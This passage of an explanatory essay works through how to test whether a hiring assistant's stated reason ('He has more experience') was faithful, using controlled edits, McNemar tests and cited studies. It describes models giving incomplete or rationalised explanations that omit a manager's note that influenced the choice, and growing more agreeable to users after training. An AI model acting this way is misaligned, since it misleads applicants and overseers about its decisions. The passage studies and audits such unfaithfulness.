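One of the inputs could ask the model to describe its own behaviour. If the assistant said that it ignored the manager's notes but changed its choice when a note changed, its description and its behaviour would score badly for consistency. Ordinary training would have to continue alongside, because a model could otherwise become consistent by giving the same useless answer to everything.

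Training can remove such a conflict by changing the description or the behaviour. Changing the description makes it more accurate. If training changes the behaviour instead, the assistant might actually start to ignore the notes, which would be good for later applicants, but its account of why it chose Ben would still be false. Pres and colleagues offer a general framework but do not report a measured gain in self-knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

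Training meant to change only how a model describes its behaviour can also change the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so to some extent they were describing what they used to do. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

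### Access to the decision, or a better theory of oneself

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that people partly learn their own attitudes by observing their own behaviour and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. A man who notices that he always volunteers for the night shift may conclude that he likes working alone. Zhou and colleagues compare their models to people who infer the causes of their own behaviour this way, and say their results are not evidence of introspection.

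On this reading, training gives a model a better theory of which kinds of information tend to sway it and on which questions it is easily swayed. The mistakes that remained after CREDIT training fit this account. In 48 of 50 false admissions the researchers examined, the model credited information it had not needed, and mistakes were more common when it was unsure of the answer. A model that estimated its dependence on the information from how well it knew the subject would make mistakes like these.

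Alternatively, training may connect the report to the states that produce the choice. Plunkett and colleagues' models became better at reporting weights for characters whose weights had never appeared in the training on reports, so the models must already have contained that information. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decisions and self-reports share an internal computation. In its experiments, accurate reports appeared suddenly, long after good decisions, which suggests that learning to choose does not automatically produce a correct description. But a shared computation could still be self-simulation, in which the model works out again what it would choose instead of consulting the choice it made.

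Both readings predict accurate reports when a model decides in its usual way. To separate them, an experimenter needs a decision that was unusual in a way the text does not reveal. The company could do this with an assistant trained to report how much it relies on experience, certificates and notes:

1. While the assistant compares two applicants, the company alters its activations so that the note counts for much more than usual. It confirms this by reversing the note under the same alteration and checking that the choice reverses too.
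2. It keeps only cases in which the assistant writes the same recommendation with and without the alteration.
3. It stops altering the activations, leaves the cached states from the decision in place, and asks the assistant how much the note mattered.
4. It gives the same conversation to an unaltered copy of the assistant, which computes its own states from the text, and asks the same question.

The copy has the same training and the same theory of itself, and it sees the same text, so it is the fairest observer to compare with the altered assistant. The two answers should agree if the reports rest on that theory, but the altered assistant should give the note more weight than the copy does if its reports draw on the decision.

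The alteration might make the note more likely to come up simply by making it more prominent. To control for this, the company should also try an alteration that makes the note just as prominent without affecting the choice, and count only the difference between the two.

### What an inferred report can satisfy

Suppose the experiment favours the theory, and the assistant correctly infers that it chose Ben for his experience. The reason can still meet Davidson's standard if the experience caused the choice in the right way, because that standard does not depend on how anyone learns the cause. It can also meet Singh's standard if the assistant represented the experience as favouring Ben when it chose. CREDIT's labels do not establish either condition, because they record only whether removing the information changes the answer. Whether the assistant meets the commitment standard depends on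 what it does with the reason afterwards.

The assistant's report of its reason would not meet Anscombe's standard, because the assistant would be learning that reason as an observer does. The report would not qualify under Sarah Paul's view either. She holds that agents know their actions by inference, but the inference starts from a decision the agent already knows they have made.

Clara could still learn why she lost from an accurate inferred report. But she would have to base her trust in it on its record in similar cases, as she would with a forecaster. If the company put the manager's notes in the system prompt, she would have little reason to trust a report from Qwen3-8B even after CREDIT training, because its balanced accuracy in that setting was only 0.63.

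## A worked case, from the question to the verdict

Clara appeals, asking whether the assistant recommended Ben because he "has more experience", as it wrote, or because of the note that the manager had met Ben and liked him. The company can answer her in five steps. The figures for the assistant are fictional, while those from named studies are real.

### Step one: fix the act, the reason and the moment

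The company saves the file exactly as the assistant received it. It also records that the assistant recommended Ben over Clara for one post, that its only stated reason was "He has more experience", and that it gave this reason in the same reply, straight after Ben's name.

The sentence therefore came too late to influence the choice, but we still need to find out whether Ben's extra year had already influenced it. A different reason given next week cannot replace the one Clara is appealing against. Asking for reasons can itself change a choice, so every test run must include the same request.

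The test files should also resemble the real ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no racial or gender bias when four models judged applicants in a simple set-up. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications for these decisions.

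### Step two: choose a standard

The right standard depends on what the verdict is for. An engineer debugging the assistant wants to know everything that changed its output, so Davidson's causal standard is enough, and the note matters as much as the experience. A manager who plans to rely on the assistant's stated reasons next month needs the commitment standard. Anyone who wants to treat the assistant as a first-hand witness to its own choices needs something like Anscombe's standard.

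For Clara's appeal, the company should ask whether the stated reason helped cause the choice and whether it left out anything important. A true but partial answer could hide what she needs to contest. The consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

European law supports the same conclusion. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as printed in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law has given employers until 2 December 2027 to meet many of the Act's high-risk duties, but the ban on automated decision-making under the EU's data protection law,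 the GDPR, still applies.

### Step three: test the note

The company takes 200 pairs of applicants from old files. For each pair, one coin toss decides which applicant the note will favour, and another decides whose CV comes first. The assistant compares each pair twice, in separate conversations, once without the note and once with it. The CVs are in the same order both times.

| | Favoured applicant chosen with the note | Other applicant chosen with the note | Total |
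|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured applicant chosen without the note | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Other applicant chosen without the note | 64 | 46 | 110 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The note raises the favoured applicant's share from 45 to 74 per cent, or by 29 percentage points. If it had no effect, switches towards the favoured applicant and switches away should be about equally common. McNemar's test, which uses only the 70 pairs where the choice changed, measures how far they depart from that:

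$$\chi^2 = \frac{(64-6)^2}{64+6} = \frac{3364}{70} \approx 48.1$$

By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 64 to 6 less than once in a trillion tries. The company can conclude that such notes change the assistant's choices, but it can't yet conclude that the note decided the choice between Ben and Clara.

Next, the company reads the explanations for the 64 switches towards the favoured applicant. Five include the note as a factor, so the mention rate is 7.8 per cent (5/64), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 per cent. Six switches went in the other direction, which suggests that about six of the 64 were random. Excluding those raises the rate to at most 8.6 per cent (5/58).

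A rate this low is plausible. Step-3.5-Flash, one of the models Young tested, acknowledged only 13.9 per cent of the switches caused by a claim about its own earlier answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to this step. It tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions using pairs of nearly identical applications, compared the decisions using McNemar's test, and checked the explanations wherever the decision changed. Adding a sentence about an applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses in the cases where the decision changed. In one case, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the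 other.

### Step four: test the stated reason

The company now takes 120 recommendations in which the assistant cited experience. It makes two copies of each file. In the first, it gives both applicants the same number of years of experience. In the second, it makes an irrelevant edit of equal length, such as changing a street address. Everything else stays the same, including any note.

Equalising experience changes 54 recommendations and the irrelevant edit changes 12:

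$$\frac{54}{120} - \frac{12}{120} = 0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35$$

The share of recommendations that change is therefore 35 percentage points higher when experience is equalised than under an edit that should not matter. To apply McNemar's test, the company needs to know how many recommendations changed under both edits. The test statistic is smallest if none did, and even then it is $(54-12)^2/66 \approx 26.7$, far above 3.84.

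The company can conclude that experience often made a difference when the assistant cited it. For the 66 cases where equalising experience changed nothing, the company would also need to equalise experience and remove the other factors at the same time before concluding that the assistant was rationalising.

These totals cover many comparisons, but Clara is asking about one. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) shows how to study a single case by asking a model the same question many times. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 judged a 26-year-old woman better qualified for a nursing job than a 54-year-old man 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender. The company could likewise run Ben and Clara's file 100 times in each of four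 versions: with the note, with the extra year, with both and with neither.

### Step five: compare the assistant with an observer

In new conversations, the company shows the assistant each of the 200 pairs and the choice it made without the note, and asks whether adding the note would change that choice. It asks another model the same question about the assistant. The assistant predicts correctly for 124 pairs (62 per cent) and the other model for 122 (61 per cent).

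Two extra correct predictions are no evidence that the assistant has information about itself that an observer lacks. Both models also did worse than a rule that always predicts "no change". That rule would have been right 65 per cent of the time, because the note changed the choice in only 70 of the 200 pairs.

Even so, this result does not prove that the assistant did not know why it chose Ben, because predicting how it would respond to a new note is a different task from reporting a choice it has just made.

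### The verdict under each standard

| Standard | Verdict on "He has more experience" | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (Davidson) | Supported, but incomplete | Equalising experience changed many more recommendations than the irrelevant edit, but the note also changed choices and the assistant rarely mentioned it |
| Consideration (Singh) | Plausible, not established | The choices depend on experience, but the company has no direct evidence that the assistant represented it as a point in Ben's favour |
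| Practical knowledge (Anscombe) | Not established | The assistant predicted itself no better than an observer did, and the company has not tested whether its explanation draws on the decision |
| Commitment (Moran, Boyle, Brandom) | Not yet tested | The company has not examined the assistant's later choices |

The verdict for Clara's appeal is that the stated reason, experience, was incomplete. Calling it a rationalisation would go too far, because experience did influence many recommendations of this kind.

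To test commitment, the company could give the assistant 100 new pairs of applicants in a conversation that still contains its explanation for choosing Ben. In each pair, the manager likes the less experienced applicant. If the assistant is committed to its stated reason, it should choose the more experienced applicant or explain what outweighs experience in that case. Pairs in which the manager likes the more experienced applicant would be useless, because either factor would lead to the same choice. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly found that the measured benefit of explanations depended on how researchers constructed the changed cases.

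### How one number could change the verdict

Suppose equalising experience had changed 14 recommendations instead of 54. That would be 2 more out of 120 than the irrelevant edit changed, a difference of 1.7 percentage points, which would not be statistically significant however the two sets of changes overlapped. The company could no longer say that experience made a difference, because changing the street address would have had almost the same effect.

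The causal verdict would become "not established", and Clara would have much better grounds for suspecting a rationalisation. Before calling the stated reason a rationalisation, the company should repeat the test on copies without the note. If equalising experience then changed many recommendations, the note had been masking the effect of experience. If it still changed hardly any, "He has more experience" would probably be a rationalisation in most of these cases.

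### Common mistakes

- **Using the wrong denominator.** If the company divided the five mentions by all 200 explanations, it would report 2.5 per cent instead of 7.8.
- **Treating any reference to the note as an admission.** "The manager liked Ben, but I considered only the CVs" refers to the note and denies its influence. If this is common, a word search will find far more mentions than a careful reader does. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues count even a denial as a mention, so their 12.4 per cent is not directly comparable with the company's 7.8.
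- **Leaving out the control edit.** The result is then a count of changed recommendations with nothing to subtract from it. Identical requests can also produce different answers, which is why Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, repeated some prompts unchanged.
- **Ignoring the order of the CVs.** If order matters, some choices will reverse when the CVs swap places. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that four models chose the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. In rankings by five other models, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an advantage for whoever came first, about as large as any demographic effect they measured. No fixed correction will therefore work, and the company should run both orders.
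- **Changing two things at once.** The note says both that the manager met Ben and that the manager liked him. If the effect shrinks when the company adds only one of these facts, the other probably mattered too. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for male versions of the same CVs. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap, and descriptive wording accounted for the rest.
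- **Comparing different applicants.** The warning sign is a gap between the groups before anyone makes a change. Vohra and Ravikiran saw an apparent effect of −0.32 shrink to −0.01 once they accounted for differences between the applications in each group.
- **Making the test obvious.** When two applications differ only in a name or a hobby, a model may refuse to choose, and the results will be full of ties. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied every such comparison.
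- **Taking a small test as proof of no effect.** With 20 pairs instead of 200, the note might have produced six switches towards the favoured applicant and one away. An exact test gives p = 0.125 for that split, so a large effect would have looked like nothing. A report of "no effect" should state the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### Wording for the company's report

The company could write to Clara:

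> The assistant recommended Ben and gave his greater experience as the reason. We tested 120 recommendations that cited experience. When we gave both applicants the same experience, 54 changed, compared with 12 when we made an irrelevant edit. Experience therefore influences recommendations of this kind. The assistant did not mention another influence, a note in your file saying that the manager had met Ben and liked him. In a test on 200 pairs of applicants, adding such a note raised the favoured applicant's share of recommendations from 45 to 74 per cent. Of the 64 explanations for choices that switched to that applicant, only 5 acknowledged the note. We therefore consider the reason you received incomplete. These tests do not show how much each factor counted in your case, whether the assistant knew why it was choosing Ben, or whether it will apply the same reason in future. We have removed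 the note from the file, and someone who has not seen it will compare the two applications again.
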